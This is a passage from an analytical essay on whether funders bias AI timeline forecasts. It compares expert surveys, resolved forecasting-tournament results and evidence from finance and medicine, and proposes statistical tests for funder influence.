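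Commenters named prominent people who had publicly said that AGI was distant, including Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also said in 2018 that AGI was nowhere close, but in August 2025 he thought it might be five to ten years away. He ran an AI company both times, so a simple incentive to promise AGI soon cannot explain his 2018 statement. That incentive could explain part of the change if competition for money and staff made early dates more valuable, but AI had also improved a great deal in between.

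The hostile reception of critics is also weak evidence about which timelines the field preferred in 2019. Researchers attacked Dreyfus because they thought AGI was near and that he was wrong. They attacked Marcus largely because they thought he was rebutting a claim that no serious person had made.

One commenter complained that someone could write an equally persuasive essay accusing the field of favoring late dates. Some people have since made a similar accusation about Cotra's report. They suspect that if she had used a faster figure for improvements in AI methods, she would have adjusted another input to keep a respectable answer. That suspicion is speculation about motives, as is much of Taylor's essay, and it fits badly with Open Philanthropy's early willingness to spend money on the chance that AGI would arrive within two decades.

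Taylor wrote that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing. Her argument about incentives therefore depended partly on her own forecast. Six years later, a participant in the original discussion wrote that they had badly underestimated the practical effects of AI, and that AI's promoters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

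That does not show that the promoters are unbiased, since someone who predicts fast progress regardless of the evidence will be right whenever progress is fast. Suppose a promoter would say "soon" with 90% probability if AGI is close and with 80% probability if it isn't. A listener who starts with a 50% probability that AGI is close should move only to 53% after hearing "soon", but should drop to 33% after hearing "not soon". Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more informative, provided we have identified that interest correctly.

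### Stock analysts

Financial forecasters have clearer interests than AI forecasters do, and their forecasts can soon be checked against what happened. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter manages the sale. The bank's analysts often then advise investors about those shares, and the bank wants to keep the company as a client.

In 1999 Roni Michaely and Kent Womack studied companies that had recently gone public, comparing "buy" recommendations from the underwriters' analysts with those from analysts at other firms. The shares that underwriters' analysts recommended performed worse before the recommendation, when it came out, and afterwards. The later underperformance is the best evidence of bias, because it shows that the advice was worse, not just different. Investors seem to have partly discounted the underwriters' advice, but Michaely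 and Womack concluded that they didn't discount it enough.

Even here the analysts may have been sincere, and their optimism may come from selection, as with the heart drug researchers. A company looking for an underwriter may choose the bank whose analysts already think most highly of it, and those analysts will tend to be too optimistic without trying to please anyone.

Analysts can also make the average opinion too rosy by staying silent. Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien found in 1997 that analysts tend to start covering companies they like and stop covering companies they dislike. If $x$ is an analyst's honest forecast and follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and everyone below the mean keeps quiet, the average published forecast is

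$$E[x \mid x > \mu] = \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx \mu + 0.8\,\sigma$$

Suppose analysts' forecasts of a share's return are normally distributed, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If only analysts with above-average forecasts publish, the published average will be about 13%, even though each of them reports an honest forecast. If half of the analysts with below-average forecasts also publish, the average is still about 7.7%.

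AI forecasters can also decline to give a forecast, and surveys of them have low response rates. A skeptic who considers AGI too vague to forecast may not respond, and an engineer who thinks it is so close that surveys are a waste of time may not either. We don't know which kind of non-respondent is more common, so we can't use the stock market result to decide which way AI forecasts lean.

### Forecasts from people with different employers

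If money biases AI forecasts, AI company employees should predict something different from other people. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the American public.

Participants first considered three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI is a useful assistant. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days. In the "rapid" one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can write a prize-worthy book and negotiate its contract. Every group considered the rapid description the least likely. Economists on average gave it a 14% chance of being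 the best match, superforecasters gave it 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

Participants then forecast the American economy twice, once taking everything into account and once assuming rapid AI progress. The table gives each group's median forecast. Karger and colleagues combined company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts" in most of their results.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | Yearly growth, 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | Share of adults in the labor force in 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
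|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The groups hardly differ about the next few years. They differ most on how much economic growth very capable AI would bring by mid-century, where the AI experts' median is 1.8 points above the economists'. This gap would be consistent with people who work on AI overrating its importance, but the median for the public, which has no obvious stake, is almost exactly halfway between the two. The economists may be the unusual group, since many reasoned from electrification and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity.

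Combining company employees with policy researchers makes the comparison less useful, because the two groups have different funders. If one group's forecasts leaned early and the other's late, the combined average would hide both leanings. Roughly 2,200 invitations, including some duplicates, went to people at AI companies, but only 30 people completed the survey, of whom 27 met the criteria. The survey took eight hours on average, and people willing to spend that long on it, even at $100 an hour, may not be typical of the industry.

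Open Philanthropy paid for the whole study, including the participants' fees. No participant earned more for giving a particular number, although the written explanations judged best won small prizes. Any influence the funder had on the questions would have affected all five groups, so comparing the groups gives evidence about the forecasters' employers but almost none about the study's funder. The field is small enough that one of the paper's authors, Basil Halperin, had also shared a first prize in Open Philanthropy's essay contest.

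One comparison in the paper does include forecasts with different funders. Karger and colleagues compare their economists' forecast of 2.5% growth for 2025–2029 with nine forecasts from official bodies, banks and other organizations. Eight of the nine were between 1.9% and 2.1%. For the late 2040s, the economists also forecast 2.5%, while the only two other forecasts available were 1.3% and 1.6%.

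The economists' unusually high growth forecast fits their funder's belief that AI will be hugely important, but there are more ordinary explanations for it than the funding. About a third of the economists study AI, the survey made all of them think about it for hours, and official forecasters may have been slow to take it into account. The only higher forecast for 2025–2029, at 2.8%, came from the White House budget office, whose budgets look more affordable if growth is high. By early 2030 we will know whether the economists or the official forecasters were closer.

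### An expert panel and the heads of AI companies

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, asks a larger group the same kind of question every month. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it, and Open Philanthropy paid to set it up. When LEAP published its first results in November 2025, the panel included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and members of the public.

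The institute found no systematic differences between the four kinds of expert. It compared them in pairs on every question where one answer clearly implied more AI progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. That is a little more than the 20 or so expected by chance if the groups agreed, but many of the comparisons overlap, so the excess may also be due to chance.

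This is good evidence against a large gap. With 76 people in one group and 68 in the other, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in averages of about half a standard deviation, but would usually miss one of 0.2 standard deviations. Only 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, where the financial interest in AGI is greatest, and comparing those 20 with the economists would reliably detect only a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The policy group also mixes people from Epoch AI, which depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, with people from general think tanks such as Brookings.

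In LEAP, the public expected less progress than experts did in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. The gap could arise because people who work on AI know more about it or because they are more attached to it, and a survey can't separate these explanations. The pattern also isn't consistent, since in Karger and colleagues' study the public gave the rapid description a higher probability than the economists did.

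The forecasts of AI company heads differ from the panel's much more than the panel members' forecasts differ from one another. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was about 100% sure that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. LEAP's experts expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030, while Amodei warned that overall unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years.

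The institute corrected its description of LEAP's best-known figure for this contrast. It first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what share of LEAP's panelists would choose the "rapid" description at the end of 2030. The two answers can differ widely. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid should answer 20%. Someone who thinks a rapid outcome is 60% likely, and that half the panel would recognize it, should answer about 30%. The corrected figure still suggests that the panel expected less progress than the executives did, but we can't convert it into a probability of AGI.

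The gap between executives' and experts' forecasts could be a funding effect, since executives need investors and predict faster progress. But part of the gap comes from how rapid progress was defined ($\theta$). The panel's description was very demanding and included new cancer cures and years of research done in days. The gap could also arise because executives see unreleased models and because journalists quote their most striking remarks.

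Selection probably matters too, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start a company to build it. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, predicted on his blog in 2011 that AGI would arrive around 2028. DeepMind was then about a year old, and AGI was not a popular pitch to investors. He held this belief before most of the money came in, though investors may then have rewarded him for it.

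### Which forecasts have been wrong so far

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can show whether a group tends to predict events too early or too late, whatever its motives. The best set of resolved forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

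Four of these concerned AI's performance on difficult tests. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
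| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected too little progress on the four tests, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results probably all reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected in 2022. If so, they count as roughly one result, and the outcomes favor the experts by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities together gives about 65 to 1, but that treats the tests as independent.

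The forecasts about green technology erred in the other direction, overestimating progress. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. The experts may simply be optimistic about whatever they study, as AI Impacts suspected of AI researchers, and their greater accuracy about AI may have been luck.

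Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was also not correlated with how dangerous they thought AI or other threats would be by 2100. No funder can therefore cite the tournament's most accurate forecasters to support its view of the long-term risks.

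The superforecasters also underestimated training costs, predicting that the most expensive run of 2024 would cost $35 million. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, though that may include more than the final training run. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, during the tournament, but had told the public nothing about it. The forecasters would have had to guess what the company was already spending, so they could have been badly wrong without any bias toward a funder.

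LEAP's early results point in the same direction. In late 2025 its panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

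A commenter on the results pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one, so AI as a whole had improved less than the scores suggest. The score of a system that would solve a third of all such problems would also vary by about 12 percentage points between sets of 15. The forecast was still much too low, since the score can only stay the same or rise before 2030.

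A larger surprise followed in mathematics. LEAP's experts had given a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions, by 2040. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents found a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. This happened little more than a year after the experts answered, though their forecast works out to a chance of about 6% a year if spread evenly over the years to 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the panel gave 81% or more, and even an 81% forecast works out to only about 10% a year.

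Some company leaders have been wrong in the opposite direction. In December 2024, Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models available, had a time horizon of about five hours, well short of what Musk had described. Amodei's prediction for 2026 or 2027 has another year to run.

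So far, expert panels have mostly underestimated AI and at least one executive has overestimated it. Those forecasts were about what AI could do within a few years, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive may not have the same errors. The tournament's next large set of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

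### Whether forecasters wrote to please Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy did not specifically fund the tournament, although the low estimates it produced resemble the comfortable answers that Yudkowsky thought a funder could get by hiring superforecasters. The organizers had more reason than the participants to care about Open Philanthropy's opinion, since their institute received a large grant from it in December 2022, and they may have been hoping for the money while the tournament was running. The organizers chose the questions and designed the discussions, but the participants made the estimates.

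The numbers are also in the wrong place. Someone trying to agree with Open Philanthropy about training costs would have moved toward Cotra's published figure of $1 billion by 2025. We can work out what this would imply with the weighted average used earlier for a forecaster who cares a quarter as much about agreement as about accuracy. Because costs differ by factors of ten, it makes sense to average their logarithms. If $r$ is the reported cost, $f$ the funder's figure and $h$ the honest estimate, then

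$$\log h = 1.25 \log r - 0.25 \log f$$

With $r$ at $35 million and $f$ at $1 billion, $h$ is about $15 million. If this account is right, the superforecasters privately expected even less than they reported, and trying to please the funder made their forecasts more accurate.

Yudkowsky's version requires the opposite motive, in which forecasters gain by disagreeing in a reassuring direction. Changing the sign of the 0.25 gives an honest estimate of about $81 million. That would still have been too low, so even this fairly strong wish to reassure would explain only part of the error. We can't tell from the forecasts which motive, if either, was present. But the superforecasters had a good reason to be honest about questions that would be resolved in two or three years, because their status depends on their accuracy scores.

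LEAP and the tournament allow a rough comparison, because Open Philanthropy funded LEAP but not the tournament. If its money had pulled forecasts toward early dates, LEAP's experts should have been less prone to underestimate AI than the tournament's experts. They still underestimated it, on both programming and mathematics. If the money had pulled forecasts toward late dates, that would not explain why the tournament's forecasts were also too low. The simplest reading is that many kinds of forecasters underestimated AI, regardless of who funded the project. The comparison is rough because the two projects had different participants and questions, and because the same institute ran both while receiving Open Philanthropy grants for most of that time.

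Open Philanthropy's money could still have mattered after the 2022 forecasts were made. Its later grants allowed the institute to continue this way of forecasting on a much larger scale, which helped determine whose predictions people would be reading in 2026.

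## How funder bias in AI forecasts could be tested

Suppose forecasters who work for a philanthropy expect AGI five years earlier than forecasters who work for a university. The philanthropy may have hired people who already expected AGI early, or its money may have changed what they expect or are willing to publish. Either could produce the gap, so we cannot tell from the gap alone which one happened. Statisticians call this problem confounding, because people's earlier beliefs can affect both who gets the money and what they conclude.

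Confounding can even reverse the apparent sign of an effect. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz, Malani and colleagues, 2023) examined whether medical researchers distrust articles whose authors disclose ties to drug companies. Among more than 17,000 articles, those with disclosed ties had over two and a half times as many citations as the rest. This doesn't show that researchers preferred them, because companies seek out prominent authors, whom others would cite anyway.

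To get around this, Leuz and colleagues used the stricter disclosure rules that many journals adopted around 2001. They found authors who disclosed a tie for the first time under the new rules, and counted citations to those authors' earlier articles. These citations fell by up to 7% relative to citations to articles by similar authors who disclosed nothing. The earlier articles had not changed, so their quality could not explain the fall.

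AI forecasts need similar care, and the right comparison depends on how the money is supposed to have had its effect.

### Applicants who won grants and applicants who didn't

To test for selection, a researcher would need a funder's list of applicants, its decisions, and forecasts the applicants made before they applied, such as those in dated blog posts or survey answers. If applicants who expected AGI early won grants more often than equally good applicants who expected it late, the funder was selecting for people who expected AGI early, whether or not it meant to.

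The test needs equally good applicants, who are hard to find. Many rejected applications are weak, and the people who wrote them may differ from the winners in many other ways. Comparing winners with applicants who only just missed out reduces this problem, but it can miss a strong preference. Suppose a funder scores each application out of 10 for quality, adds 2 points if the applicant expects AGI soon, and funds every total of 8 or more. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff will include about the same share of these early forecasters, so comparing the shares won't reveal the preference. Comparing quality scores would reveal it, because early forecasters needed only a 6 and other applicants needed an 8.

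In a better test, outside reviewers would rate the applications with the forecasts removed, and researchers would then compare success rates among applicants with similar ratings. In this example, early forecasters with a rating of 7 would win grants while late forecasters with the same rating would not. Even this test would miss anyone who didn't apply because they thought the funder disliked their views.

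The cutoff is more useful for testing whether a grant changes forecasts. Luck largely decides who gets the money near the cutoff, so winners and losers should start out with similar views. If the winners' forecasts then move further toward the funder's than the losers' do, the grant is probably responsible for the difference. The comparison with losers is needed because forecasts across the field have moved earlier since 2020. If winners' forecasts move from 2045 to 2035 while losers' move from 2045 to 2037, the grant accounts for two of the ten years.

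That two-year difference might not be bias either. A grant gives researchers time to study the question, and what they learn may give them good reasons to change their forecasts. The rejected applicants may also have found money elsewhere. If it came from a funder with the same views, both groups' forecasts would shift in the same direction and the test would miss the effect.

We can learn almost nothing about funder bias from one group's forecasts before and after a grant unless we can compare them with forecasts from applicants who were turned down. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a large grant to the AI Futures Project. That December the project published a new model, which predicted that AI would fully automate coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model had (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). This change would have disappointed a funder who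 wanted early dates. But the project had rebuilt its model, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated, and we don't know what it would have published without the grant.

A further problem with trend estimates is that the measuring instrument can change at about the same time as the funding. METR has revised the set of tasks behind its time horizons. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven AI systems that METR had measured on both versions, and found that each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). Anyone who joined the old series to the new one would see progress appear to speed up by about a fifth, even if AI were improving at a constant rate. If a grant had arrived between the two versions, they might wrongly attribute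 the speedup to the grant.

### Sponsored questions and random ones

To test for agenda-setting, a researcher could compile a long list of reasonable questions about AI progress and draw some at random. The same forecasters would answer both these and the questions that sponsors had paid for. The researcher would then put all the answers on one scale, such as how much each implies AI progress has sped up since last year. If the answers to the sponsored questions implied faster progress on average, readers who saw only those would get an exaggerated picture, even if every answer was accurate.

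Whoever writes the long list also has an agenda. The list could start from Costa's sorting of 56 sources into 16 kinds of measurement, including energy use, reliability, human preferences and results in real workplaces. Some funders also have good reasons to ask unrepresentative questions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, the institute paid Epoch AI to explore why AI researchers disagree about the automation of their own work. A government worried about fast progress would be right to ask that question, even though a random draw might never include it.

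Costa's audit also shows how narrow the current evidence is. It covers 62 AI systems, which Costa chose partly for their importance, so it isn't a census. Of its 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's time-horizon work. Squaring each source's share of the results and adding the squares gives a concentration of 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so the 16 sources are about as diverse as 1.85 sources of equal size. Costa does not criticize METR for this, but no other program has measured the same thing for as long, so nobody can estimate how much METR's methods affect the results.

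Researchers can avoid the problem of differing questions by comparing funders only where the question is the same, as Oostrom did with pairs of drugs. COMFIT, a medical research consortium whose method the Peer Review Congress describes, compares commercially funded trials with other trials in the same meta-analysis. It discards meta-analyses in which all the trials had the same type of funding, because these allow no comparison between funding types.

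If we applied that rule to AI timelines, we would have to discard most of them. All six of the outside groups described earlier have taken money from the same two funders. The study by Karger and colleagues put identical questions to five groups of people, but one philanthropy paid for all the answers. Some groups are also hard to classify by type of funding. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists both grants and contracts with companies and governments, so its forecasts could count as philanthropic, corporate or public.

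Two sponsors could create the missing comparison by agreeing on one question, recruiting one pool of forecasters, splitting the pool at random and each paying for half. This would rule out differences in the forecasters or the question as explanations for any gap between the two groups' forecasts.

### Rerunning a model with other people's inputs

Sarma and colleagues report that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential timeline models, check them for coding errors, or test how much their results change under different assumptions. A test for biased assumptions would need to include that kind of sensitivity analysis.

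1. People who don't know the model's answer list the values they consider defensible for each input.
2. Someone runs the model with every combination of those values.
3. They check where the published date falls among all the dates that come out.

The simplified version of Cotra's model used earlier is small enough to calculate every combination of inputs by hand. For medium-length tasks it has three inputs, each with an early, a middle and a late value. The 27 combinations give dates from 2032 to 2066. The middle values give 2041, which is also the median of all 27. A forecaster who published 2035 would be reporting one of the five earliest results.

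One early result is weak evidence of bias, since a forecaster who picked a combination at random would land among the earliest five about 19% of the time. A pattern across many models would be more convincing. If a funder had paid for ten models and all ten gave dates earlier than the median of their own combinations, the odds against this by chance would be about 1,000 to 1. That assumes the ten teams chose their inputs independently, and modelers often borrow from each other. The pattern also wouldn't show whether the funder had changed the modelers' choices or had hired modelers who would have made those choices anyway. Randomly assigning sponsors to teams working with the same data could separate these two explanations, and would add a funder to the kind of experiment that Borjas and Breznau analyzed.

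The closest thing to this test is an exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* takes a 2023 Epoch AI model and replaces some of its inputs with forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament. The model predicts when AI will make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year.

| Source of the inputs | Yearly improvement in methods | Cost of the largest training run | Yearly growth in that cost | Median date |
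|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults | 1.6 to 4.5 times | $60 million (2023) | 34% to 91% | 2036 |
| Tournament experts | 1.4 to 1.7 times | $60 million (2024) | 6% to 20% | 2052 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 1.2 to 1.6 times | $35 million (2024) | 6% to 11% | 2065 |

Changing three inputs moved the date by 29 years, and growth in spending had the largest effect. Epoch AI's defaults extend past trends and draw on research published after the tournament, and the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already below Epoch AI's estimate for 2023. The 29-year shift therefore isn't evidence that Epoch AI chose its inputs to please anyone. Both organizations also depended on Open Philanthropy, so the comparison holds the main funder roughly constant.

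The exercise also shows that this kind of test can miss a model's most important assumption. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of such growth by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when the institute asked them directly. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from something other than the three inputs, perhaps the model's structure. A researcher who varied only the listed inputs could declare a model unbiased without having tested that assumption.

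### Scoring the text of reports

Funding may also affect how researchers describe their results. Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp looked for this in a 2022 study of 26 university energy centers in the United States, Britain and Canada. As they explain in Springer Nature Communities' *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, they used public information about donors to identify centers that depended heavily on fossil fuel companies. They then scored the tone of 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources with VADER, a program that rates text by its positive and negative words.

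Centers with a lot of fossil fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy, and their tone was about as positive as that of gas industry associations. Centers less dependent on fossil fuel funding were more positive about solar and hydroelectric power than about gas. The heavily funded centers also wrote more positively when they mentioned companies that funded them, which is harder to explain by a general interest in gas.

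Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy was among the centers with fossil fuel money. Jason Bordoff, who works there, and his Columbia colleague Geoffrey Heal objected that VADER measures the tone of a whole sentence, not the writer's opinion of gas. In *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025), they gave VADER a made-up sentence in which people were happy to be rid of natural gas, and it returned a strongly positive score. VADER had rated 68% of the center's 1,556 sentences about gas as positive. When they asked ChatGPT about the attitude toward gas in each sentence, it rated 24% as positive and 65% as neutral.

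About a third of the 1,556 "sentences" were bits of tables, footnotes and page headers, and VADER rated almost 80% of these as positive. Removing them would lower the share of positive sentences only from 68% to about 62%, so this flaw is less serious than the confusion between tone and opinion.

An inaccurate measure can still detect a difference between groups if it makes the same errors for each. If VADER overstated every center's enthusiasm for gas equally, the gap between centers would remain. In their response, Bordoff and Heal rescored only their own center's sentences, so their figures don't show whether the gap would remain if every center's were rescored.

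Their objection to the comparison group is stronger. Columbia's center writes about geopolitics and energy markets, including Russian gas exports, while many of the centers without fossil fuel money concentrate on climate change. Even honest researchers would write about gas in different tones if they studied such different subjects. *Comments on Almond et al* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025) adds that the study's results for oil went the other way, with centers less dependent on fossil fuel money more favorable, although most of the donor companies earn more from oil than from gas. *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025) points to a longer paper from September 2025 that also rejects the study's suggestion of influence.

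Incomplete donor records were another difficulty. Many centers published nothing about their funders, and only 23% of the reports that MIT, Columbia and Stanford published between 2009 and 2020 acknowledged a funder. A center that did not disclose its fossil fuel funding would end up in the wrong group, which would probably make the measured gap too small.

Even with a newer program, such as a language model, finding spin requires comparing the tone of a conclusion with the study's result. *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* (Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues, 2024) used language models to score the conclusions of about 1,500 trials in three leading medical journals. The tone was positive in 35% of industry-funded trials and 25% of the others. But the main result was also positive in 82% of the industry-funded trials and 54%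 of the others, so the industry-funded researchers had more to be positive about.

AI timeline forecasts usually give a date that can be recorded directly, so there is no need to measure their tone. Tone matters more in summaries, which many more people read. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in a blog post that superforecasters were the most bullish group about AI beating them at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the full report told "a very different story". Good Judgment is a rival forecasting organization and has an interest in the dispute, but anyone can check this sort of claim. Readers who don't know the funder could estimate the results from the summary alone, and a researcher could then check whether their errors lean in opposite directions for different funders' reports. This would extend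 Cochrane's comparison of results with conclusions from drugs to AI.

### Changing what people know about the sponsor

Anticipation is the easiest mechanism to test by experiment, because a researcher can control what people know about a sponsor. Doctors have already taken part in experiments of this kind, though as readers of research. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American internists short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary listed a drug company as the funder, listed the US government, or didn't mention funding.

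The doctors could tell rigorous trials from weak ones. But at every level of rigor, they rated a trial's methods lower, and were less willing to believe and act on its results, if it carried a drug company's name. Because the labels were assigned at random, the doctors' earlier beliefs cannot explain the difference.

The experiment measured how much readers trust industry research, not whether the research is trustworthy. Readers could distrust a study because of funding that had no effect on its authors, or overlook funding that did. The setup may also have affected the result. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) mentions that the doctors knew the trials were imaginary and what the study was about, so some may have given the skeptical answer they thought a good doctor should give.

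Two later experiments found no clear effect from disclosing industry funding. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) used 75 real summaries of industry-funded trials and did not tell the 354 French doctors who read them that the study was about funding. Naming the company changed the doctors' confidence by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale (confidence interval −0.6 to 1.0). *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a Dutch experiment with psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding had no clear effect on how reliable a trial seemed. These studies and the earlier one differ in country, specialty and materials, so we can't be sure that knowing the purpose explains the different results. It would still be sensible to hide the purpose from AI forecasters.

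An experiment on forecasters would measure their own answers instead of their opinion of someone else's.

1. Forecasters give a date for AGI without hearing who is paying.
2. Half of them, chosen at random, then learn that an AI safety philanthropy is a sponsor. The other half learn that, say, a national statistics office is. If both really are sponsors, nobody has to lie.
3. Everyone reads the same new evidence, which gives them a natural reason to answer again.
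4. The researcher compares how far the two halves moved.

A difference in forecasts would show that the sponsor's name affects them, but finding no difference wouldn't rule out an effect, because people may guess differently about what a sponsor wants and their adjustments may cancel out. The researcher should also ask each person, at the end, what date they think the sponsor expects, and check whether their forecast moved toward it. The researcher should publish the predicted direction in advance, because it is easy to invent a motive for an AI funder that would explain a shift either way.

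Naming the sponsor can also change a forecast for reasons other than bias. If a respected philanthropy cares enough to ask about AGI, a forecaster might reasonably take that as a sign that AGI is near. Finding no effect would not rule out bias among grant recipients, because someone who gets $100 for an afternoon's work has much less to lose by disappointing the sponsor than someone whose salary depends on a grant renewal.

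Comparing private with public answers comes closer to that situation because it can include people who already depend on a grant. But people also adjust their public forecasts to avoid looking foolish or annoying colleagues. To isolate the funder's effect, a researcher would keep every answer out of public view and randomly vary only whether the funder sees the forecasters' names.

### Waiting for the answers

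Once a question resolves, we can calculate each forecast's signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome. Unlike most accuracy scores, it distinguishes forecasts that are too high from forecasts that are too low. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the forecasts of two groups with different funders, and $y$ is what happened, the difference between their errors is

$$(f_A - y) - (f_B - y) = f_A - f_B$$

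If both groups answered the same question, we can measure how far apart their forecasts were without knowing the outcome. We need the outcome only to determine which group was closer.

Signed errors are much more useful when the groups answered different questions, as AI forecasters usually have. Subtracting the outcome from each forecast removes $\theta$, the true value of the quantity being forecast, and leaves the error. A researcher can then compare one funder's forecasts of benchmark scores with another's forecasts of training costs, after putting the errors on a common scale and setting their signs so that a positive error always means the forecaster expected too much progress.

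This test needs no access to a funder's files, but it has the same weakness as the grant comparison, which is that people with different beliefs attract different funders. It can also count one surprise several times, as with the tournament's four AI tests. Every group that happened to answer questions about language models would then look too pessimistic, regardless of who funded it.

### How many forecasts it would take

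Detecting a smaller effect requires a larger study. Oostrom found a sponsor effect of 0.17 standard deviations for psychiatric drugs, so a study of AI forecasts could reasonably aim to detect an effect of 0.15. If forecasters' dates for AGI had a standard deviation of 20 years, an effect of that size would be a shift of three years.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time. For two equally large groups of independent forecasts, the number needed in each is

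$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84}{0.15^2} \approx 697$$

where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because $d$ is squared, small effects are expensive. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues planned for 118 doctors per version of a summary, which was enough to detect an effect of 0.5. Looking for 0.15 with the same design would take about eleven times as many.

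Forecasts from one organization are not independent, because colleagues share data, methods and lunch. If each organization supplies $m$ forecasts and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the required number rises by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 forecasts per organization and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Each group then needs about 4,670 forecasts, from about 233 organizations. Collecting more forecasts from each organization would reduce the number of organizations needed only slightly, to about 209 per group even with unlimited forecasts from each.

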